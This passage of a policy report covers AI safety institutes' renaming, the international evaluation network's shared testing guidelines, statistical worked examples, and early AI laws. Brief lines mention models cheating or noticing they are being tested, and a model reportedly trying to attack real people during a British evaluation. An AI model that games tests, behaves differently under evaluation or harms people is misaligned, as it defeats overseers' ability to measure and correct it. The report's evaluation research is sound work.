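Three days after the summit, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and have a new team on criminal misuse, but would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

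Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, saw the new institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of advanced models, whose cyber vulnerabilities could themselves threaten national security. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the institute's name than about whether its work continued, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

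The critics were right about bias, since the institute stopped working on it. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of the department would handle it. But in the same letter he kept one of the central safety concerns, that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The institute was still publishing research in 2026 on whether people can monitor advanced AI systems, so the change was narrower than the new name suggests.

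In late May, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename the US institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same duties as before. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept a large role for testing. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The statement was more combative about dealing with other countries, directing CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and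 help ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

Carvao (2025) read the change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for ARI, called it a continuation of the institute's core mission. ARI's description was more accurate about the testing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI later evaluated Chinese models and, in May 2026, announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

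Carvao described the purpose more accurately. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* points out that the White House's July 2025 plan never mentions "AI safety", although it has a section on testing and discusses control, robustness and national security risks. The National (2026) reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium also became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026, with innovation and adoption among its goals.

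The American absence from the joint tests is harder to interpret. The reports by Vij and colleagues and Seah and colleagues both list only the other nine members as participants, even though the cybersecurity part of the agent test used CAISI's code. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) credits the US with some input on cybersecurity work in February 2025 but rates the evidence for this as low. The lists don't show why the US was absent. CAISI's creation can't be the whole explanation, because it came in June and the language test was complete by February.

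### Two readings of the Network's new name

CAISI hosted the Network in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS research conference. The members confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

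Some observers saw a retreat from safety. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, presented the Network's new name as one more in a series of renamings. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes a similar argument about the British and American institutes and the summits, whose titles went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. Each change had its own cause, but together they moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

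The British and American governments instead describe a group that has concentrated on what it does best. UK AISI writes in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the Network has "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation. NIST adds in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An administration with those aims would find it easier to belong to a network for measurement than to one for safety. All ten members stayed, and the name may have been changed to keep the US in, though neither government said so.

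Both readings are probably right. A neutral name helped hold the group together, but the group has since done less testing together. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed everything the Network had published by October 2026 and found no joint exercise by the whole Network after the agent test of July 2025. Members wrote shared guidance instead, starting with a list of points agreed in San Diego. They did not settle whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm), a question that a network devoted to safety would have found hard to leave open.

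### What each government wants from testing

The American and British governments both put national security first, but they want different things from cooperation. NIST's announcement describes the Network as a place to advocate for US interests. The British announcement describes testing as a way to build public trust, so that people adopt AI and the economy grows. It also presents the coordinator's role as a chance to shape how other countries measure AI.

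The EU has a law to enforce, so it needs results that can withstand a company's challenge. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026.

Singapore is more interested in finished products. An essay its institute wrote for the Network discusses how to test a whole system, including everything a company builds around the model, in realistic conditions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the essay. Singapore's proposed ISO standard for testing generative AI has a similar practical aim.

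Japan's and Kenya's priorities are clearest from their work in the joint tests. Japan helped lead the language test, translated material and ran its own tests. This fits its institute's early emphasis on evaluation methods and standards. Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and handled the Kiswahili translation and analysis. It wanted tests that cover the harms and languages its own people encounter.

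Kenya's concern with capacity is common among governments. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

### China outside the Network

China announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the safety institutes, around the time of the Paris summit. CSIS noted that it does not function in quite the same way as the British and American institutes. It brings together existing Chinese organisations.

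In July 2025 China and the US each published an AI action plan. According to Just Security, the Chinese plan calls for more testing, timely risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, and preparation for emergencies. It is vaguer than the American plan, which names particular risks and the agencies that should evaluate them. The two governments' positions had moved closer together, as China slowly paid more attention to the risks of advanced AI and the US paid less. Both now treated safety as secondary to growth.

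China also wanted an institution of its own. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. China presents the organization, whose proposed headquarters is in Shanghai, as a way to help countries build their own AI capabilities.

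Testing does not seem to be its main purpose. A separate Chinese initiative is closer to the Network's work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched it in Geneva the same month, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. The Network still consisted of its ten founding members that summer, so China had not joined at a lower tier, an option Adan, Guest and Araujo had considered in 2024.

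### A coordination game with two tests

Countries can disagree about testing even when they all want a common method. Suppose countries A and B each have a test for the same danger. Both would gain from using one test, because they could compare results and companies would only have to prepare for one. But each prefers its own, which its staff already know. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
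|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's test | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Agreeing on either test would be stable without enforcement, because a country that switched alone would see its payoff fall to 0. The difficulty is choosing between the two tests, since both countries get nothing if each holds out for its own.

The game also has an equilibrium in which neither knows what the other will do and each picks its own test with probability 3/5. B then expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from adopting A's test and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from keeping its own, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. The same is true of A. The chance that they end up with the same test is

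2 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 12/25, or 48%.

Each country expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by giving in.

Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) used this kind of game to explain international disputes over matters such as radio frequencies. States often agree that they should coordinate, and their relative power determines whose preferred arrangement they adopt. A powerful state can influence who takes part, who moves first and what the others stand to lose.

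A small change in the payoffs shows how much this can matter. Let the countries write a compromise test in which a share *s* follows A's design, so that A gets 2 + *s* and B gets 3 − *s*. A standard bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the compromise that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If both get 0 without an agreement, that product is

(2 + s)(3 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2.

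Now suppose that A is home to most of the big developers, so its own test is worth 1 to it even if B does not adopt it. A's gain from an agreement is smaller by 1, and the product becomes

(1 + s)(3 − s), which is largest at s = 1.

A now gets its whole test, even though A still gains from the agreement and B would be just as well off without an agreement as before. The US is in roughly A's position, because it can test leading American models whether or not anyone else copies its methods.

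Mattli and Büthe (2003) argue in *Setting International Standards* that early drafting also matters, because the advantage in international standard-setting goes to those who learn about a proposal in time and can represent their interests effectively. Latecomers have to pay to switch standards. European firms did well in ISO and IEC partly because their national standards systems fitted the international bodies better than the fragmented American system did. In the game, if A commits to its test before B chooses, B can get only 2 or 0, so it chooses 2 and A gets 3.

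NIST reported that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guideline on benchmark evaluations. NIST has a reason to play up its influence, but UK AISI also describes the Network's later best-practice document as building on NIST's guideline. Having a draft ready therefore seems to have let the US shape the shared method even though it missed the joint tests of 2025. Singapore gained influence by running the language test on its own platform and writing the annotation guide.

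The payoff of 0 is too low for voluntary guidelines, because two institutes with enough staff can each run both tests. It becomes more realistic once a law attaches negative consequences to the result.

### Secret tests and unequal budgets

The game assumes that A can show B its test. Doing so may be unwise if the test measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The questions could themselves be dangerous, and a developer who saw them could train a model to do well on them.

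Governments have mostly done sensitive testing on their own or in pairs. In November 2024 the US set up a taskforce that brought together its AI Safety Institute and the departments responsible for defence, energy, homeland security and health. The pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the US and UK shared that month covered biological and cyber capabilities, TIME reported. The Network's own exercises used less sensitive material, such as public benchmarks and simulated fraud.

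In February 2026 the Network's list of open questions included what evaluators should share. In July, Canada's institute proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withhold hazardous data and details of successful jailbreaks. This is sensible, but an institute that cannot see another's test questions cannot trace a scoring fault as the institutes did in 2024.

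Unequal budgets also matter because a country that can't afford to run a test has no credible alternative to using someone else's. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined who did what in the Network's three published exercises. Singapore and the UK led all or part of each exercise and ran models in all three. Australia ran models in two, and the US, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU in one each. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs.

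Kenya's role grew from annotating answers to writing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya therefore had little control over the automated judges, although Kiswahili was one of the languages in which they were least reliable. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues classify Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". That seems too strong for work in which Kenyan staff chose some of the harms to test and received credit as authors. As the researchers acknowledge, the records cannot show whether Kenya chose this role, and Canada, a rich country, had a similar one.

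Institutes have tried sharing the work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea pooled their expertise to test whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to decide first what result would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. These steps save money, but they don't give a poorer member its own computers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of an exercise. For African institutes, they also want multi-year funding and dedicated computing power. Direct access would be the cheapest to start with, at least for open-weight models.

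### Lenient testers and rival groups

Developers' incentive to choose the most lenient tester creates a different game. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both test strictly and 2 if both are lenient. If only one is lenient, it attracts the developers and gets 4, while the strict one gets 1. Each country does better by being lenient whatever the other does, so both get 2 when they could have had 3. An agreement on strict testing therefore needs enforcement, unlike the agreement on a common test. Cihon called this kind of agreement an enforced standard.

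The public might not notice a developer doing this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when a company refuses the UK institute early access to a model, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Governments have tried a few partial remedies. Institutes can test open-weight models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The Network's guidance covers how hard testers should try to bring out what a model can do (elicitation), which should make lenient tests easier to recognise. CAISI also has agreements with five large developers, including the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are voluntary and a developer could leave. Publishing every refusal would be a simple improvement, though companies might then be less willing to negotiate over access.

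Rival groups of states could also make a split permanent. If one group settles on A's test and another on B's, each member coordinates well with its own group and has little reason to switch. Such groups are already forming, although not yet around tests. The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI. By the following summer it had 24 signatories, and China's organisation had 29.

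Tanner and colleagues summarise a forum where officials and researchers doubted that either group offered much of substance. Participants noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed up to the Chinese organisation, and some thought it was mostly for show. Several still worried that the two groups together would make AI governance look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. Participants also thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

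The UN has tried the widest alternative, a dialogue in Geneva open to all 193 member states. A second session is due in New York in May 2027, the last under its current mandate. The dialogue is too broad to settle how to score a test. Participants in the forum saw more hope in narrow cooperation between the US and China, for example on how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The two countries would need some shared way to describe what a model had done, but neither would have to adopt the other's tests.

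## December 2025 to July 2026: the first shared guidelines for testing

After the agent test of July 2025, the Network's members shifted from joint testing to writing guidance on how to test. They agreed on some general points in San Diego in December 2025, published them in February 2026 and finished a 20-page guideline in July 2026. The United States released its own draft guideline in January 2026.

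### Eight agreements and five open questions

UK AISI lists the points on which members agreed in San Diego:

1. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should report their methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the test, at least in principle.
3. They should match the test to its purpose, which may be to find the best a model can do or to see how it performs in expected use.
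4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately in a report, including how they elicited the model's capabilities.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Results should be robust and should generalise, so evaluators need uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions.
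8. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in them.

NIST called this a "preliminary consensus", and most of it would be hard to disagree with. The most substantive point is about matching a test to its purpose. In the 2024 pilot, the American and British institutes got different reading scores from the same model. Under the San Diego text, both scores can be right, as long as each institute states which kind of performance it was trying to measure.

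Members left five questions open. One was whether an evaluation needs a risk model, since some tests, such as public benchmarks of general ability, don't measure a risk. Three others were what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, what information they should share, and how flexible a template for test reports should be. The last was how to test whole AI systems and not just models, though everyone agreed that systems need testing.

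### The American draft

NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, its draft guideline on automated benchmark tests, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI, but also for people who read test reports before buying something.

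NIST was fairly open that the subject is unsettled. It asked commenters which practices were already established, which were only emerging, and when other kinds of test would be more useful. Civil rights and civil society groups commended the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped NIST would strengthen and expand it. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may struggle to tell who influenced the text.

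NIST does not seem to have published a final version by early December 2026, eight months after the comment period closed. The Network's July guideline cites the initial draft, mostly for details it chose not to repeat. An evaluator who follows the international guideline closely therefore has to rely on a national document that NIST may still change.

### A ministry's question in two languages

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guideline for third-party evaluators who want to run existing automated tests, mostly of capability. For example, an education ministry deciding whether to pay for university students to use a certain model might hire a small testing firm to find out whether the model can answer graduate-level science questions in English and Kiswahili.

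The firm should first write down why it is testing. It might want to check whether one model is good enough for students or to choose between two models, and this purpose affects almost every later decision.

Next, the firm should define its "measurement construct", the ability it wants to measure. The Network's own example, answering graduate-level science questions, is still too broad. The firm has to settle which sciences the ministry cares about, whether a correct answer needs a correct explanation, and whether a reply in English counts when a student asks in Kiswahili. It also has to acknowledge what it has excluded.

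The Network also advises measuring the components of an ability separately. A model could fail a Kiswahili physics question because it is bad at physics or bad at Kiswahili. Easy questions in Kiswahili would help testers tell which.

Beyond that, the guideline is little help with the ministry's second language. It mentions languages once, in its opening sentence, and gives no advice on translating questions or comparing scores between languages. The gap is strange because the members had agreed in San Diego that evaluators should consider languages, and their two joint tests in 2025 had shown many of the ways translation can distort a score. The guideline probably omits this advice because it excludes advice on building new tests, and translating a benchmark comes close to building one. The reports on the joint tests would help the firm more.

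### Choosing and checking a benchmark

The firm should then survey the public benchmarks. For each one, it should record what the benchmark is meant to measure and how well it does so, and read some of the questions if it can. It should also check the difficulty, number and variety of the questions, and the risk of contamination, meaning that the model may have trained on the test.

An obvious candidate is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. NIST tried out its statistical methods on this and two other benchmarks, using results from 22 models. By the end of 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so it would barely help the ministry choose between two of the best models. It may still be hard enough to show whether a cheaper model is adequate. The questions are also public, and translating them into Kiswahili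 only partly protects against memorisation, since a model may still be able to use an answer it memorised in English.

The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy for a machine to score. Software can mark a multiple-choice test in seconds, but students rarely ask multiple-choice questions. If the ministry cares about explanations, the firm will probably need a judge model and should check its grades against human experts' grades on a representative sample.

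One technique the Network suggests for this is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automated ones. In its simplest form,

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (experts' average − judge's average) on the small set.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, it passes 89 and the experts pass 80, a gap of 9 points, so the corrected score is 90 − 9 = 81%. If the judge made 11 mistakes on those 100 answers (10 too lenient and 1 too strict), the standard error of the corrected score is about 3.3 points. With the experts' 100 grades alone, the standard error would be about 4.0 points. The 1,000 automated grades add only a little precision because this judge makes too many mistakes.

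The firm should make the correction separately for each language. Kiswahili was among the languages in which judges and people disagreed most in the 2025 agent test.

### Identical marking, adapted prompts

After choosing a benchmark, the firm writes its protocol, the full set of procedures for running the test. At this stage, the Network distinguishes between two things that evaluators often conflate when they discuss treating models equally.

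The firm should always mark every model's answers the same way. If it uses a stricter rubric or a different grader for one model, the scores partly reflect the marking. It may need to vary how it gets the answers, including the wording of the prompt and the model's settings. A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another, and the ministry then learns little from a low score about what the second model could do with a better prompt.

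Both problems came up in the 2024 pilot. Singapore's faulty arithmetic score resulted from a marking error, while the American and British reading scores differed because of the prompts.

Suppose the ministry is comparing models A and B. With the same plain prompt, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. The firm then finds that adding an instruction to work through the problem before choosing raises B to 79% and leaves A at 80%. The 10-point gap is the better guide if students will simply type in their questions, and the 1-point gap is better if a supplier will put its own instructions in front of every question.

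The firm needs to apply the same marking standard in English and Kiswahili, which may require different code for each. For example, software that looks for "The answer is C" will miss the Kiswahili equivalent, "Jibu ni C".

The guideline is vaguest about how much effort to spend on each model. A firm could spend a week improving one model's prompt and an afternoon on another's without clearly breaching it. Under the guideline, the firm should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so a careful reader could notice the imbalance, but there is no minimum effort for each model. A fixed number of attempts per model would be an easy rule to add, although it would still favour models the firm already knows well.

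### Elicitation, and how many questions it uses up

Adapting prompts creates another danger. If the firm keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, and then reports the score on those questions, the score will be too high. The Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and it advises splitting the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

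- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving the prompt and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the firm leaves alone until it has finished tuning.

For GPQA Diamond, this could mean 4, 146 and 48 questions. With a score of 80% on the 48 evaluation questions, the 95% margin of error is

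1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 48) ≈ 0.113, or 11 points either way.

The ministry could hardly use a result that might mean anything from 69% to 91%. According to a footnote in the guideline, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. The firm should give the footnote more weight than the main text. If it used 50 questions for tuning, it would have 144 left for the final test, and the margin would fall to about 6.5 points. Using all 198 questions for the test would reduce the margin only to 5.6 points, so tuning on 50 reduces precision only slightly.

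The firm also has to choose and document the model's settings. The Network warns that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model fully repeatable, because the way a provider groups requests together can still change the output. Two providers can also serve nominally the same model with different limits on input length, or in a more compressed form. More reasoning effort generally improves scores but costs more. The firm should also report whether the model's safeguards were on. The model might refuse a question about a pathogen, and the ministry needs to know how often this would happen to its students.

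Another choice is how to combine repeated attempts. Take a question that a model gets right 60% of the time, and let the model try it five times:

| Scoring rule | Expected score on the question |
|---|---|
| Average of the five attempts | 60% |
| Correct if at least three attempts are correct | 68% |
| Correct if at least one attempt is correct | 99% |

The Network advises choosing a scoring rule that reflects what the test is meant to measure. If the test is meant to measure how well a model answers a student who asks once, the average score across attempts reflects that. Counting a question as correct if any of five attempts succeeds would be a particularly bad rule for this benchmark. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random would get at least one of the five attempts right 76% of the time.

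### Running the test and finding its faults

The Network recommends using established software, such as the UK's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, and giving each version of the test a clear version number. The firm should start with small runs and scale up once these work. It should keep complete logs, including the judge's, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting. It should not rely on average scores alone.

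The firm should debug throughout testing, reading transcripts, especially of failures, to look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors, quiet refusals and cheating. A model with internet access might find the benchmark's answers online, so the firm should switch access off unless the task requires it. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, the firm should report this and discuss how it might affect the results, although a model may have detected the test without mentioning it.

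One of the recommended debugging checks doesn't work as written, because it relies on an exploratory set that may have only five questions. Evaluators are advised to check that results on this set are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, in case a provider is serving a faulty or degraded version of the model. With five questions, a healthy model with a true score of 80% would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time, and a damaged one with a true score of 60% would get four or five right about 34% of the time. Evaluators should use their tuning set for this check instead.

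Once the test has run, the firm still has to make sense of the results, and interpretation is outside the guideline's scope. It tells evaluators to report uncertainty but doesn't explain how to compare two scores. Say the model answers 118 of the 144 questions correctly in English and 106 in Kiswahili, a gap of 8.3 points. If the firm treats these as separate samples, the 95% margin on the gap is 9.6 points, and the model might be equally good in both languages. But the questions are translations of each other. If the model got 18 right only in English and 6 right only in Kiswahili, the standard error of the gap is

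√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)² / 144) / 144 ≈ 0.033.

The margin is then 6.5 points, so the gap is probably real. The same answers can support either conclusion, depending on a choice the guideline doesn't cover.

Two firms could therefore follow the guideline and still give the ministry different scores, because they could choose different benchmarks, prompts and counting rules. The guideline standardises the records more than the results, but the records are still useful. In 2024, engineers from three institutes needed each other's code and logs to find out why their scores differed, and a firm that follows the guideline would have those ready. It might also have registered its plan before seeing the model, as the Network suggested after the pilot. The guideline describes preregistration as best practice, but only in its glossary and not in its steps.

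### The risks outside the guideline

The Network leaves out several kinds of test, most of which relate closely to the dangers that led governments to found the institutes:

| Type of test left out | What it investigates |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and other safeguard tests | Whether users can get around a model's protections |
| Agent evaluations | How a model performs long tasks with tools |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
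| Human uplift studies | Whether people can do more with the model than with, for example, an internet search |
| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Open-world evaluations | How a model handles realistic tasks outside a fixed benchmark |

Loss of control, for example, depends mostly on what agents do and how they are inclined to behave, so a test of science questions reveals very little about it. In July 2026, the month of the guideline, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a British evaluation, a failure that only agent and propensity tests could have measured.

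UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's evaluations as aiming to measure capabilities that may pose risks. For misuse, automated tests can measure some of these capabilities, but not all. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it produced in partnership with the American centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

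Such a benchmark works best as a screen. If a model does badly on questions about dangerous chemistry after serious attempts at elicitation, it probably can't teach anyone much. If it does well, evaluators still need an uplift study to find out whether a person could turn its answers into a weapon. As models improve, fewer of them will score badly, and evaluators will have to rely more on the kinds of test that the guideline leaves out. Most of the risk that motivated the institutes probably already falls within what those tests measure.

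The Network's reply is that new third-party evaluators will probably run automated tests among their first, so it makes sense to start with these. Many of the practices also carry over. Agents need separate tuning and evaluation sets too, and their logs matter even more. The Network refers readers to existing advice on agents and uplift studies, and UK AISI reports that its next round of best practices will pay particular attention to agents. The United States has moved on to uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on the subject for comment in November, with a deadline of 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that also appears in the American centre's new name, CAISSI.)

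This is a good defence of the order in which the Network is working, but a less convincing account of the guideline's purpose. The Network wrote the guideline to help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI, and the ministry's question is a typical example of such a decision. An institute checking an unreleased model for dangerous abilities is doing a different job. The Network says only that it "may" address the missing kinds of test, other than those for agents, in future.

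### From a model to a tutor that students use

Three institutes published papers on the questions left open in San Diego. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adapts IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, the voluntary guide on which Singapore based its proposed ISO standard. The paper starts from the fact that people usually use a model as part of a product, which may also search documents, filter questions and answers, remember earlier conversations and take actions.

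These additions change what can go wrong. A general model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund. A good benchmark score for the model doesn't rule out any of these errors.

If the ministry's supplier builds a science tutor that looks things up in approved textbooks, Singapore AISI advises the firm to test it with the same access that students will have, including the same filters, memory and tools, in an environment where mistakes can't affect live services. The test questions should resemble what students really ask, including vague questions and attempts at misuse. The firm should assess both the tutor's answers and how it reaches them, but the right measure depends on the product. Checking that tools ran in a set order suits a fixed procedure, while an agent that can choose its own steps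 is better judged by whether it reached the right milestones.

Deciding what counts as a pass is hard when every product is different. Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with its previous version, with people or with similar products. It also suggests naming failures that would be unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, then fixing and retesting the system until they stop.

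The firm should be careful about concluding that a failure has stopped. If a failure doesn't occur in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, that limit is 1%, so if students ask the tutor 100,000 questions a term, it could still fail up to 1,000 times. For rare but serious failures, evidence that a safeguard works for a known reason is likely to be more useful than another hundred clean tests.

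Testing whole systems also makes international comparison harder. Singapore AISI acknowledges that results depend heavily on context and are difficult to compare, and it calls for shared reporting standards. For example, an AI tutor in Kenya and one in Canada would have different textbooks, filters and users, so ranking their scores would make little sense even if testers followed the same procedure.

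### What to publish

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose a test's purpose, method and limits, the exact model and settings, and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts matters because the ministry's firm might also work for the model's developer. The paper also recommends sharing details of the questions that affect the result. For example, the answer to a question about who is prime minister of Canada changes over time.

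ISED also wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The interval is lopsided because a score can't exceed 100%, and the standard formula from the statistician Edwin Wilson reproduces it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with p = 0.83, n = 100 and z = 1.96.

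ISED adds that a second model with 87 correct answers might be no better, since the two intervals overlap. A question-by-question comparison supports the same conclusion, even in the case most favourable to the second model, where it correctly answers every question the first does plus four more. If the models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. But overlap is a poor general test, because the ministry's English and Kiswahili scores also have overlapping intervals, and comparing them question by question still suggests a real gap.

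The hazardous data and jailbreaks that ISED would keep from the public could still go to the developer or to trusted bodies such as the Network's members. This tiered approach deals with much of the tension between openness and safety, but it depends on the trusted bodies being willing to share with each other and on their contracts with developers allowing it.

Harmless questions may also need protection, because developers can train on anything public or use published questions to generate similar ones. ISED proposes keeping part of each benchmark private and comparing scores on the public and private parts. It thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially, but doesn't specify how much. It also considers report templates useful as long as they stay flexible, which does little to answer the San Diego question.

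### Testing on a small budget

On priorities, France's institute advised evaluators to start from the decision at stake and test lightly first. According to UK AISI's summary of the paper, evaluators should also establish whose decision it is and state the limitations of their tests. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes related research on how evaluations can provide useful information about risk without being too burdensome. The Network cites that research for evaluators with limited resources, but its own guideline still leaves open what to drop.

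The French approach could save the ministry a lot of money. If the ministry would buy the model at any score above 70%, the firm could start with 40 questions in each language. With 36 correct in English, Wilson's formula gives an interval from 77% to 96%, which is entirely above 70%, so no more English questions are needed for the decision. With 30 correct in Kiswahili, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%, which includes 70%, so the firm should spend the rest of its budget on Kiswahili questions.

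The approach is riskier in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a light test may miss an ability that appears only after careful elicitation. If an institute stops when a light test finds nothing, it could clear a model that a better-funded institute would have flagged. A small budget is therefore a reason to test for fewer dangerous capabilities, but thoroughly, or to ask a richer institute for help.

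## 2025 and 2026: laws begin to arrive, and what they take from earlier testing work

One of the main arguments for founding testing institutes early was that legislators could later adopt their methods. By December 2026, the EU, South Korea, Japan and California had passed AI laws, and members of Congress had proposed a federal one, which was enough to check whether this had happened. These texts contain a good deal of earlier voluntary work, but more of it seems to come from companies and other legislatures than from the institutes' joint tests.

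### What the EU requires developers to test

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, the makers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Article 55 calls for evaluations using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't set out a protocol.

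Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues wrote its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it had to show compliance another way.

Before releasing a model, a signatory of the Code identifies the risks, analyses them (partly by testing) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

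The tests must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Broadly, a test has internal validity if the score reflects the model rather than a fault in the set-up. Singapore's first arithmetic score in the 2024 pilot lacked internal validity because the software was rejecting correct answers. External validity means the result holds outside the test, which is doubtful when an agent can tell that its tools are fake. A test is reproducible if somebody else can repeat it and get the same result.

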